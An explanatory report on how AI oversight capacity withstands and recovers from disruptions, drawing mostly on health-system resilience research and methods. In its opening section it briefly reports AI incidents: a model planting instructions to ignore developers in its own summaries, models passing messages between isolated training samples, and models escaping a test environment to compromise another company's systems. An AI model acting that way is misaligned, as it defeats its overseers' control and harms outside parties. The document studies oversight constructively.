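# How AI Oversight Holds Up in a Crisis and How It Recovers

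## What is AI oversight capacity, and what can disrupt it?

AI oversight is the work of testing AI systems, monitoring what they do and stopping them when they do something dangerous. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A handful of companies build these models and use them in their own research, often before anyone outside has seen them. Oversight capacity is the staff, time, computing power, access to the models and authority to act on test results that this work requires. Any of these can be lost or reduced. For example, a company can rush a release to keep up with a rival, a safety team can resign, a new government can change its testing centre's orders, or an accident can occupy staff for weeks when they would otherwise have checked the next model.

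Much of this oversight is voluntary. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to the most capable systems, and treated companies' own commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the latter. Companies can withdraw voluntary commitments, which is one reason to ask how oversight holds up under pressure. Researchers who study health systems have asked the same question about clinics in epidemics and wars, and their vocabulary fits AI oversight reasonably well.

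### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from September 2026, is a convenient example because the company wrote a lot about how it checked the model.

Oversight starts before a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the company contains the model in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments); internal deployment, when staff use it and the company monitors its behaviour closely; and external deployment to customers. Safety incidents can occur before release. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that an unreleased model of the Astra family had inserted instructions to ignore developers' messages into the summaries it carried forward from its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another of the six cases, models used an internal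 software repository to pass messages between training samples that the company had believed to be separate. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, as an aspiration.

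Monitoring a model's internal use can catch failures that testing misses. In July 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model it had trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on these failures.

Those pre-deployment tests include dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could carry out, or seriously help with, acts such as cyberattacks or weapons development. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor, groups them into biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous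 threshold. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and has sometimes assumed that a model was over the threshold because it could not rule that out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, because with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

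That finding informs the release decision. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking capabilities to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level cannot be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Amazon's senior leadership similarly reviews the safeguards report as part of a "go/no-go decision", according to a company rule quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores Amazon 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management about risk. At both companies, the executives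 who make the final decision are also responsible for the business.

The developer releases the model with a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days after the company announced the Critical finding, covers internal deployment, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), how well people can monitor the model, and dangerous capabilities. It also includes results from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

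*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) observed that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. It proposed three levels of access, from querying a model with almost no background information to full inspection of its internals with comprehensive documentation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have worked through an external interface, so they could not see the systems in which a company runs its own agents. An embedded assessment puts evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluation group METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.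 By November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors.

Incident response is the part of oversight that nobody can schedule in advance. Under OpenAI's written plan, staff sort reports from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press, contain the problem, look for its cause and determine whether the law requires them to report it. In September 2026 the company added a disclosure procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin give the deadlines as six business days for a case that is ready to publish, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases. Employees overruled by colleagues can go to senior leadership.

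| Oversight function | Who performs it | What it leans on most |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and internal use | Company safety and security staff, using automated monitors | Computing power; authority to halt a run |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Company teams, government testing bodies, independent evaluators | Specialists; time before release |
| Release decision | Company leadership, with a safety group advising and a board committee overseeing | Authority to say no |
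| System card | Company teams | Staff time; willingness to publish |
| Outside testing | Government bodies such as the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI; independent evaluators | Access; time |
| Incident response | Company response teams, occasionally with outside investigators | People at short notice; access to logs |

Regulators' role in these functions is mostly to set duties and receive reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for qualified independent evaluators, and Illinois requires a yearly outside audit of large developers, as Charnock and colleagues note. The duties can be narrow. For example, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the legal definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

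### What the work needs

One investigation was short of people, time, access and authority all at once. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's reporting duty did not apply. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the terms: seven questions agreed in advance, no chance to query the main model involved, and a right for OpenAI to redact anything non-public from the report. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and that there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Computing power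 therefore only partly made up for the shortage of people.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether one input to oversight can replace another. They used small neural networks as stand-ins for auditors and varied the networks' size, their access to a model's internals and the number of queries they could make. Queries and size mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treats two groups of people differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input. Access to a single hidden layer was also crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, while extra queries and size helped modestly.

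The stand-in auditors were very small, as were the models they examined outside the lie-detection task, so these exchange rates are not reliable estimates for a frontier company. The experiments also did not include staff or authority. Still, the pattern suggests that an evaluator who loses access in a crisis may be able to compensate with more queries when the task is simple measurement, but probably cannot when someone may have doctored the evidence.

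Safety monitoring also uses computing power inside the AI companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra load at 20% during development. This is one trade-press figure for one company, but a company in a race would be tempted to cut a load of that size.

### Functions, teams and paper

An oversight function is a task, and a team is the group that currently performs it. People easily confuse the two because the news is usually about teams. If a company dissolves a safety team and its members carry on the same tests in another department, the function has survived. A function can also be lost while the team keeps its name and headcount, for example if management moves the team's launch reviews to a day before release. Two outside organisations tested Astra's alignment, so if one had withdrawn, some outside testing would have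 continued, though not necessarily of the same things. Rost's definition of institutional resilience includes this kind of redundancy and the absence of single points of failure.

An oversight function can also exist on paper but hardly operate in practice. Company documents leave room for this. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, and other frameworks provide for external evaluation "as appropriate". Even when a person is formally in the loop, they may lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call this "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They propose that organisations test reviewing power directly by measuring how many minutes a reviewer spends on each case, what share of deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches, and how often an objection changes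 the outcome. The approval rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything might be looking at a very good system or might be rubber-stamping.

The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it doesn't show how common fictional oversight is at AI companies. The measures are still useful because an organisation could take them in a quiet month and again in a bad one.

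### Shocks, stresses and lapses

Health researchers do not quite agree on what a shock is. *Strengthening health systems resilience* (Thomas, Sagan and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a sudden and extreme change that affects a health system, as distinct from predictable, enduring stresses such as an ageing population. The review *Health System Resilience* stresses the additional burden that a shock puts on the system, usually for a short time. *Conceptualising and assessing health system resilience to shocks* (Ismail, Bell and colleagues, 2022) found no consensus definition and noted that some shocks start inside the system. For AI oversight, a workable definition of a shock is a sudden event that cuts oversight capacity or raises the demand on it. Chronic stress is lasting pressure, such as short staffing, with no clear start or end.

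The distinction between shocks and stress matters for measurement because a shock has a date, which allows a before-and-after comparison. In practice, the two overlap. *Stress Testing the Capacity of Health Systems to Manage Climate Change-Related Shocks* describes how accumulated stress leaves a health system more vulnerable when a shock arrives. Similarly, an AI evaluation team that has been two people short for a year would presumably cope worse with a sudden incident than a fully staffed one.

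A lapse is a period in which people do not perform an oversight function, or perform it below its earlier or required standard. A lapse can happen without a shock. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which draws partly on 14 expert interviews, describes operators who review an AI agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never intended to give up. Oversight can also fail without a lapse, as when OpenAI's tests missed the misbehaviour of its long-running model in July 2026. The company had run the tests, but they were no longer good enough for that kind of model.

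Four kinds of disruption recur in the AI record, and they draw on different inputs:

- Competition takes time, because each extra week of testing is a week in which a rival may release first.
- Loss of staff takes people, along with whatever they knew and had not written down.
- A political or geopolitical crisis takes authority and access, above all from government testing bodies, whose mandate and budget depend on the government of the day.
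- A serious incident takes attention, since investigators and engineers drop other work to deal with it, though it may also bring new authority and money.

Competition is mostly a chronic stress. *What Is Resilience and How Can It Be Nurtured?*, a review of research on organisations, lists competition among the everyday challenges that studies outside health have examined. But a rival's surprise release can turn competition into a shock for a few weeks.

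Lapses in oversight are often partial. Testing can continue while publication stops, but outsiders would find this hard to tell from a complete halt. The end of public reports by the US government's testing centre raises this difficulty. A company might keep its cybersecurity tests and drop the biological ones, or run the full set on a weaker version of the model than the one it releases. It therefore makes sense to assess each function separately, asking whether it fell below its earlier level after a disruption, how far and for how long, and whether it recovered and stayed recovered. The answers also help show whether an organisation absorbed the disruption, adapted to it or transformed itself.

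Measuring a decline in oversight requires an earlier standard for comparison, and such standards are poorly documented for AI. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from the previous October. Under the new procedure, an eleven-month delay would be an obvious lapse for any case that was ready to publish, but there was no deadline when the incident happened, so the delay broke no rule. Promises to test "as appropriate" also don't specify how much testing is required. For most functions, a researcher has to reconstruct the earlier standard from release dates, old system cards and the outside testers named in them.

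## How do health researchers define and measure resilience?

Clinics count births, vaccinations and consultations every month, so health researchers usually have the pre-crisis baseline that AI oversight lacks. They can use it to work out how far a service fell in a crisis and when it recovered. This work draws on the idea of resilience, which engineers, ecologists and psychologists had used for decades before the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa made it a common term in health research.

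### The idea after Ebola

The Ebola outbreak overwhelmed the health systems of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and people with other illnesses lost care too. Kruk, Myers and colleagues noted in *What is a resilient health system?* (2015) that Liberia had fewer than 100 doctors for about 3.5 million people. Poverty alone did not explain the collapse, however. In *Towards an understanding of resilience*, Hanefeld, Mayhew and colleagues (2018) observed that some facilities and services withstood the epidemic better than others that were about as short of money. Researchers began to use "resilience" for whatever else explained the difference.

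The idea of health system resilience grew out of economic downturns as well as Ebola. *Building a health system resilience framework* traces the first frameworks to 2013, when researchers examined how downturns affect health systems. This earlier work is relevant to AI oversight, which can lose funding and political support over months without a sudden emergency like an epidemic.

Later papers often borrow Kruk and colleagues' definition of resilience as the capacity to prepare for crises and respond to them effectively, keep core functions going during them, and reorganise if lessons from the crisis make it necessary. They also treat a fast recovery as a main measure of success.

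### Five features and three responses

Kruk and colleagues proposed five features of a resilient health system. The last column of the table is an analogy, and no health evidence supports it.

| Feature | In a health system | A possible counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | Managers have a current map of staff, equipment and weak points, and surveillance that picks up threats early | A current list of who can run which test; monitoring that covers training runs |
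| Diverse | Clinics handle a broad range of problems, so staff investigate an unfamiliar illness instead of dismissing it | Testers who can look into strange behaviour that no existing evaluation covers |
| Self-regulating | Staff isolate the threat while core services carry on, with spare capacity to call on | An incident team separate from the people testing the next model |
| Integrated | Agencies and private providers share information, staff and money under agreements they made beforehand | Access agreements that companies and outside evaluators sign before a crisis |
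| Adaptive | Services change under pressure and work better afterwards | New tests after a miss, like those OpenAI built in July 2026 |

Two other ideas from Kruk and colleagues apply more directly to AI oversight. They distinguish "slow variables", such as buildings and trained staff, from "fast" ones, such as isolation units, which a government can add during an emergency. In AI oversight, computing power for extra tests is closer to a fast variable, while evaluators who understand biological weapons take a long time to train. Kruk and colleagues also argue that a resilient system need not be self-sufficient, because strong outside connections let it draw on other people's resources in a crisis.

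The evidence for the five features is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Enhancing the Understanding of Resilience in Health Systems* reviewed 12 studies of real shocks in low- and middle-income countries, including epidemics, earthquakes, floods and an insurgency. It confirmed all five and added five more themes, including foresight, motivation and emergency preparedness. After the 2011 earthquake in Van, Turkey, for example, rescue teams lacked information about available resources and could not locate collapsed buildings, so they wasted time on site inspections. But the review used the five features as its coding scheme, so it was likely to find them. Nine of the 12 studies also looked at the system only after the shock. People who have been through a disaster can often explain why things went well or badly, but their accounts don't establish that a system with these features beforehand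 would have done better.

Kruk, Ling and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in *Building resilient health systems* (2017). In their case studies of Lebanon, Liberia and Indonesia, most elements of resilience emerged after the crisis. Lebanon took in Syrian refugees equal to about 30% of its population. In 2015 its government and partner organisations opened 20 public health centres and supported 100 private ones, which raised primary care capacity by 40%. The timing suggests that elements of resilience may be partly a result of getting through a crisis rather than the reason a health system gets through it.

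Another widely used framework, from *Governance and Capacity to Manage Resilience of Health Systems* (Blanchet, Nam and colleagues, 2017), distinguishes three responses to a shock, largely by the resources involved. A system absorbs a shock when it delivers the same services, in quantity, quality and fairness, with the same resources. It adapts when it delivers the same services with fewer or different resources by reorganising the work. It transforms when it changes its functions and structure to suit a changed environment.

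Suppose an AI company has a serious incident. If its testing team can help with the investigation and still run every planned evaluation with its existing staff, it has absorbed the shock. If a third of the team then resigns and the rest run every evaluation to the same standard by automating some of the work, they have adapted. If the government responds by making outside testing a condition of release, the system has transformed. A team that drops a third of its evaluations has done none of these things, even if its managers call the change adapting, since both absorbing and adapting require the team to maintain its level of service.

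Transformation is the least well understood of the three. *Re-evaluating Our Knowledge of Health System Resilience During COVID-19*, a review of 63 publications, found that topics such as information sharing, leadership and learning were well understood, but that transformation was among those that remained uncertain.

### Stages of a crisis, and strain without a start

Thomas and colleagues, writing for the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, divide a crisis into four stages: preparedness, the onset of the shock and the alert, the shock's impact and management, and recovery and learning. This division helps to distinguish faults that can look alike. For example, a long gap between the onset and the alert points to poor detection, while a long third stage may only mean that the shock lasted a long time. The last stage should feed into the first, but they warn that people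 often neglect this link once the system is back to "normality".

The stages fit poorly when strain has no starting point. Barasa, Cloete and Gilson (2017), in *From bouncing back, to nurturing emergence*, proposed the term "everyday resilience" for the capacity to keep delivering good services under ongoing pressure. The research consortium RESYST gives examples from local health services: policy directives from above, unstable delegation of authority, unpredictable staff and changing patient expectations. These stresses usually occur together and affect the same people. According to Topp (2020), researchers who study everyday resilience see it as a mixture of the same three responses, absorbing, adapting and transforming.

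Witter, Thomas and colleagues (2023) sorted crises by how long they last and how predictable they are, which goes further than dividing them into shocks and stresses. Their five types are short shocks, such as a train crash or a cyberattack; long shocks, such as a pandemic; repeated short shocks, such as hurricanes; chronic stressors, such as an ageing population; and chronic dysfunction in unstable places. Absorbing a short shock may be enough. In a long one, people tend to exhaust their ways of coping, and the system then has to change. Witter and colleagues consider absorbing and adapting ineffective for chronic problems.

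On this scheme, competition between AI companies is a chronic stressor, while rivals' launches are more like hurricanes, since everyone knows that another is coming. If the health advice carries over, a company that asks its evaluators to work faster each time a rival releases a model is treating a chronic problem with a remedy for short shocks. But the advice rests on expert judgement rather than a comparison of outcomes, so it gives only weak support for conclusions about a different field.

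### Measuring what a shock cost

One of the two main ways researchers have tried to measure resilience is to score a system's capacities before a crisis. Kruk and colleagues proposed a Resilience Index of this kind in 2017, and *On the resilience of health systems* calculated scores for the 47 countries in the World Health Organization (WHO) African Region. By April 2021, 98 countries had completed a WHO-led evaluation of their preparedness, but Witter and colleagues report that indices of this type were relatively poor at predicting how health systems responded to COVID-19.

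They recommend looking at outputs before, during and after a shock instead. Kruk and colleagues had also considered routine service data useful for showing the "slope" of resilience, which is how far and how fast a system returns to its baseline or better. Similarly, Foroughi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 43 studies in *Toward a theory-led meta-framework for implementing health system resilience analysis studies* and named the level of recovery and the time it takes as two indicators for the recovery phase.

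A common method for studying outputs in this way is the interrupted time series, which researchers have used to follow services in Liberia through Ebola and in ten countries through COVID-19. It has four steps:

1. Choose an output that people have counted in the same way throughout. Set the date of the shock from outside evidence, not from the point where the numbers drop.
2. Fit a trend to the months before the shock. In the simplest case this is a straight line, E(t) = a + b × t, where t is the month, a is the starting level and b is the growth per month. Health data often need a seasonal adjustment as well.
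3. Project the line forward past the date of the shock. This projection is the expected trend, an estimate of what would have happened without the shock.
4. For each month, subtract the actual output, Y(t), from the expected output. The gap, E(t) − Y(t), is the estimated loss.

Many researchers fit a single equation to the whole series instead:

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × S(t) + d × M(t) + error

S(t) is 0 before the shock and 1 from then on, and M(t) is the number of months since the shock (0 before it). The coefficient c estimates the immediate change in level, and d estimates the change in slope. For a service that collapses and then gradually recovers, c is negative and d is positive.

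Both versions assume that the old trend would have continued. If a company loses half its safety staff in the same month that it changes its release schedule, the gap reflects both events. A second series, such as output at a company that changed its schedule but kept its staff, can help separate their effects.

Three numbers describe the gap:

- **Depth of loss** = the largest value of [E(t) − Y(t)] / E(t)
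- **Time to recovery** = the first month, r, in which Y(t) is at least E(t) and after which it stays there
- **Cumulative loss** = the sum of E(t) − Y(t) from the first month of the shock to month r

If output has not recovered, r is undefined, and the cumulative loss is a running total up to the latest month. A researcher also has to decide how many good months count as a lasting recovery.

### An invented example

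A hypothetical evaluation team completes 10 evaluations a month until a shock cuts its output to 4. Its monthly output then rises by one evaluation each month.

| Month of the shock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Shortfall if the need stays at 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Need if it grows by one a month | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
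| Shortfall if the need grows | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the need stays at 10 evaluations a month, the depth of loss is 60%, the team is back at full output in month 7, and the cumulative loss is 21 evaluations. If the need instead grows by one a month because the company is releasing more models, the team is still back at 10 evaluations in month 7, but the company needs 16. By then the team has missed 42 evaluations, and the monthly shortfall hasn't shrunk. To catch up by month 7, the team would have had to regain two evaluations a month instead of one.

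A return to the old level is therefore not necessarily a recovery. The depth of loss doesn't show the problem, since it is 60% in both cases, and an interrupted time series might not show it either. If the team had completed a steady 10 evaluations a month for two years before the shock, the projection would be flat, and the method would show a full recovery in month 7 even if demand had started to climb. For AI oversight, it makes sense to draw one line for the trend expected from past output and another for the amount of testing that current releases and the company's own rules require.

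Small numbers also make it hard to tell when a team has recovered. If evaluations finish at random times, at an average of 10 a month, chance alone will produce a month with 4 or fewer about 3% of the time and a month with 8 or fewer about a third of the time. The initial drop would stand out fairly well, but nobody could say with confidence whether the team had recovered in month 5 or month 7. A national health system that records thousands of clinic visits a month has much less of this problem.

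Counting evaluations also gives each one equal weight, so a team could appear to recover by running shorter tests. Some missed work is also harder to make up. A clinic can often vaccinate a child a few months late, but a test that should have come before a release loses much of its value once customers have the model.

### Criticisms of the concept

Critics have complained about the word "resilience" for almost as long as health researchers have used it. One complaint is that it has no agreed meaning. Poroes, Seematter-Bagnoud and colleagues (2023), in *Health System Performance and Resilience in Times of Crisis*, counted 13 frameworks for health system resilience, and Foroughi and colleagues say the variety confuses researchers and policymakers. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that the vagueness may be politically useful, because people with different agendas can agree on the word.

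Witter and colleagues reply that the definitions have more in common than it seems. They generally specify the conditions under which a system has to show resilience and what counts as showing it, usually maintaining core functions. Resilience also differs from strength, since a system can be strong in stable conditions and still be vulnerable to shocks. This answer is good enough for measurement, because researchers can agree on how many evaluations a team missed without agreeing on what resilience is, but it is less helpful for certifying an organisation as resilient.

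The criticism about power is harder to answer, because a measure of output can show that a service continued without showing who bore the burden. Witter and colleagues give the example of a clinic that always has essential medicines in stock. It might have a reliable supply chain with built-in reserves, or its front-line staff might be begging supplies from neighbouring clinics and taking informal payments from patients to buy more. The stock figures would look the same in both cases. Witter and colleagues also report the counter-argument that a shock can free front-line workers from slow and ill-informed orders and let them come up with something better.

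In *Factors of Power and Equity*, Topp (2024) answers the criticism by defining resilience more narrowly, as a capacity that does not guarantee ethical outcomes. During COVID-19, for instance, many hospitals kept working by taking resources from other parts of the health system, which left patients with other conditions and some of the staff worse off. Topp adds the power of the people involved to Blanchet and colleagues' framework and asks separately what allows a system to respond, whose interests shape its response, and whether the results are fair. Kruk and colleagues reject the idea that communities should cope with a crisis alone and would judge resilience by equitable gains in health.

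Narrowing the concept this way seems right for AI oversight too. A company might keep its testing on schedule during an incident by taking people off the monitoring of internal use. The number of evaluations would not fall, but the risk would have moved to internal use. It also matters who draws the expected trend, because a company that chooses its own baseline can choose one that makes recovery easy.

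A related objection is that talk of resilience can praise staff for coping with neglect. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Lessons from a global review of health system resilience* accepts much of this. It warns of "malign resilience", in which short-term coping hides a system's weakness and takes the place of lasting change. It recommends combining adaptation with longer-term efforts to address the shortage of resources. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to recognise malign resilience. Researchers could check for it by recording the strain on staff alongside their output. An evaluation team that completes all 10 evaluations by working every weekend has a cumulative loss of zero, but its overtime and sick leave would probably be higher than usual.

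### Looking for early warnings in sick leave

In *Measuring Health System Resilience During the COVID‐19 Pandemic Using Dynamic Indicators*, a Dutch team (Oreel, Hadjisotiriou and colleagues, 2025) tried to use sick-leave records to measure resilience as well as strain. They used critical slowing down, an idea from the study of complex systems. As a system loses resilience, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Each month's figure then resembles the previous month's more closely (a rise in autocorrelation), and the figures may also vary more widely.

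The researchers asked 45 healthcare experts to choose the most relevant of 25 indicators of whether care was available. The experts rated waiting times highly, but there were no suitable public data, so the team used sick leave among health workers, which also scored well. The team had monthly figures from January 2019 to December 2022 for four healthcare sectors and 25 regions. After removing the slow trend, they calculated autocorrelation and variability over a moving 13-month window.

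Short-term sick leave rose from 3.2% before the pandemic to 4.5% after it, and long-term leave rose from 3% to 4%. Autocorrelation increased during the pandemic, as the researchers had expected. Its trend averaged 0.46 for short-term leave and 0.52 for long-term leave, on a scale where 0 means no trend and 1 means a perfectly consistent rise. Results for variability were less consistent, with no significant rise for short-term leave.

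The study found little evidence that these warning signs predict increases in sick leave. Across the 25 regions, a rise in autocorrelation had no significant relationship with the increase in either short-term or long-term leave. Variability was associated with the increase in short-term leave but not in long-term leave. Across the sectors, autocorrelation was related to long-term leave only under some settings for removing the trend, and there were only four sectors to compare. Limburg-Noord, the region that the pandemic hit hardest, seemed to lose less resilience than Zeeland, the least affected. Oreel and colleagues suggest that the first wave had prepared Limburg-Noord for the later ones, which is possible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

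The rise in autocorrelation is hard to interpret. The team had only 14 months of pre-pandemic data and needed 13 for the first window, so it could not check whether autocorrelation had already been rising. COVID-19 waves also lasted for months, so one month of high sick leave would tend to follow another whatever the state of the workforce. Removing the trend may not have removed all of this effect. Oreel and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and it doesn't show that the method can give warning of a decline.

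Studies of COVID-19 cases, which have far more frequent data, have had mixed results with similar signals. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, used daily figures from 24 countries and found that combined signals could predict sharp increases in cases, but better in some waves than in others. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, found that the indicators generally fell before Europe's second wave, although in theory they should have risen. They attribute this to conditions changing again before the first wave had fully settled. AI companies that release one model after another may similarly not give their safety teams time to settle between releases.

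Sick-leave figures would also be much noisier for an AI safety team of a few dozen people than for a national health workforce. Simple records of vacancies, overtime and the time reviewers spend on each case are probably more useful for now.

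## Which health services stopped in past crises, and which kept going?

Researchers have followed health services through the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, COVID-19, and the sudden cut in American health aid in 2025. Each time, some services fell much further than others. Screening and testing usually fell sharply, while drug treatment for people already diagnosed with HIV usually fell very little. This matters for AI oversight because much of it, like screening, is a search for problems that nobody has noticed yet. The pattern has exceptions, the largest being Liberia during Ebola.

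### Liberia during Ebola

Wagenaar, Augusto and colleagues (2018), in *The 2014–2015 Ebola virus disease outbreak and primary healthcare delivery in Liberia*, followed ten services from January 2010 to December 2016 at 379 public clinics serving about 2.6 million people. They left out the county around the capital, Monrovia, where many private clinics don't report to the health ministry. They used more than four years of records from before the outbreak to project an expected trend for each service, and counted a service as recovered once it had exceeded that trend for three months in a row.

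All ten services fell sharply in the first four months of the outbreak, which began in June 2014. The table gives five of them.

| Service | Fall from May to September 2014 | Recovered by |
|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations | 67% | February 2015 |
| Malaria treatments | 61% | May 2015 |
| Treatment of acute respiratory infections | 61% | February 2016 |
| First dose of a five-in-one childhood vaccine | 49% | June 2016 |
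| First antenatal visits | 35% | November 2016 |

Eight of the ten services took more than a year to recover, and clinic visits as a whole took 23 months. Wagenaar and colleagues estimate that the clinics lost about 776,000 visits in that time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 101,000 to 1.48 million, so there was very probably a loss, but its size is very uncertain.

Some of the recovery dates are misleading. Measles vaccination fell furthest and recovered first, because special campaigns raised it to 163% of its pre-outbreak level in January 2015. It dropped again when the campaigns ended, and by May it was at 74% of its level a year earlier. Its recovery date would be later if output had to return to the expected trend and stay there to count as recovered. First antenatal visits recovered last, but their estimated cumulative loss was small and could have been zero.

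Malaria treatment was back above the expected trend by May 2015, and in December 2016 clinics gave 49% more malaria treatments than in December 2013. Wagenaar and colleagues suspect that the outbreak had led to more malaria, because so many people missed treatment and prevention work stopped. If they are right, some of this apparent recovery was due to the extra malaria.

Liberia lost 184 doctors, nurses and midwives to Ebola, 8% of the national total. But household surveys cited by Wagenaar and colleagues suggest that distrust of the government and the health system, more than any shortage of care, was the main reason people stopped coming. Some patients also went elsewhere. In Monrovia, births in public clinics fell sharply while births in private clinics rose by a similar amount, so records from only one type of clinic can overstate how much care was lost.

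Other studies of the epidemic found smaller losses on average. *Utilization of non-Ebola health care services during Ebola outbreaks* (Wilhelm and Helleringer, 2019) combined 235 estimates from 22 studies in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and found that use of health services fell by 18% on average. The losses grew with the local level of Ebola. Use hardly changed (−0.5%) where there were fewer than 0.5 cases a week per 100,000 people, but fell by 18% where there were between 0.5 and 2.5, and by 28% where there were more.

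This gradient is plausible but not very precise, because many of the estimates came from the same studies. Small studies tended to report larger falls, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish dramatic results. In studies of more than 50 facilities, the average fall was 9.5%.

### COVID-19

In the COVID-19 pandemic, health services often fell sharply before cases peaked. *COVID-19 and resilience of healthcare systems in ten countries* (Arsenault, Gage and colleagues, 2022) examined 31 services at nearly 95,000 facilities. It used an interrupted time series to compare 15 months of records from before the pandemic with nine months from after its declaration in March 2020. Disruption was worst in April and May 2020 in all ten countries, but cases in the harder-hit countries didn't peak until June or July, or late October in Nepal. Laos recorded only 41 cases in all of 2020,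 but some of its childhood vaccinations still fell by more than 10%.

The size of the drop varied widely by type of service. Cancer screening, tuberculosis detection and HIV testing fell by 26% to 96%. Breast cancer screening, for example, fell by 69% in Mexico and 96% in Chile. Total outpatient visits fell by 9% to 40%. Maternal care fell in roughly half of the countries, by 5% to 33%. The number of people receiving HIV drugs hardly changed in Ethiopia, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea, the four countries that reported it.

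National income did not explain which countries did well. Ethiopia and South Korea, the poorest and the richest of the ten, were among the least affected. Arsenault and colleagues suggest more specific reasons. South Korea had about three times as many hospital beds per person as the average rich country, so it could give many of them to COVID-19 patients without closing other services. In Chile, midwives provide all maternal care, and the government did not move them to COVID-19 wards. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, so the explanations are weaker evidence than the figures.

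Much of the disruption seems to have come from the response to the virus. *Associations between the stringency of COVID-19 containment policies and health service disruptions* (Reddy, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compared monthly services in the same ten countries with an index of how strict each government's rules were. Each ten-point rise on the 100-point index was associated with a fall of 3.3 percentage points in services. Curfews were associated with the largest fall, about 14 percentage points, while the number of COVID-19 cases had no association with services. Strict rules may have coincided with other things that kept patients away, such as fear, so the study cannot separate the effect of a curfew from that of the alarm that led to it.

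*Health system resilience during the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Ledesma, Chrysanthopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared yearly hospital data from 32 mostly richer countries. Hospital stays, excluding those of COVID-19 patients, were 18% below the expected number in 2020 and 16% below it in 2021. Countries with stricter rules lost more stays, as in the ten-country study, but here so did countries with more COVID-19 deaths. Countries with more health workers and wider insurance coverage lost fewer.

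Both results can be right. Deaths are a better sign of overwhelmed hospitals than case counts, especially where testing was limited, and overcrowding affects hospital stays more than vaccinations or check-ups. But both studies compare whole countries, so neither can show that more staff or looser rules would have kept services going.

Ledesma and colleagues also found that hospitals protected urgent operations more than those that could wait. Operations that could wait fell 21% below the expected number in 2020, while urgent ones fell 12% below. Knee replacements were down 26%, but caesarean sections only 2%. Surgery then recovered faster than hospital stays, and its shortfall in 2021 was about 8%.

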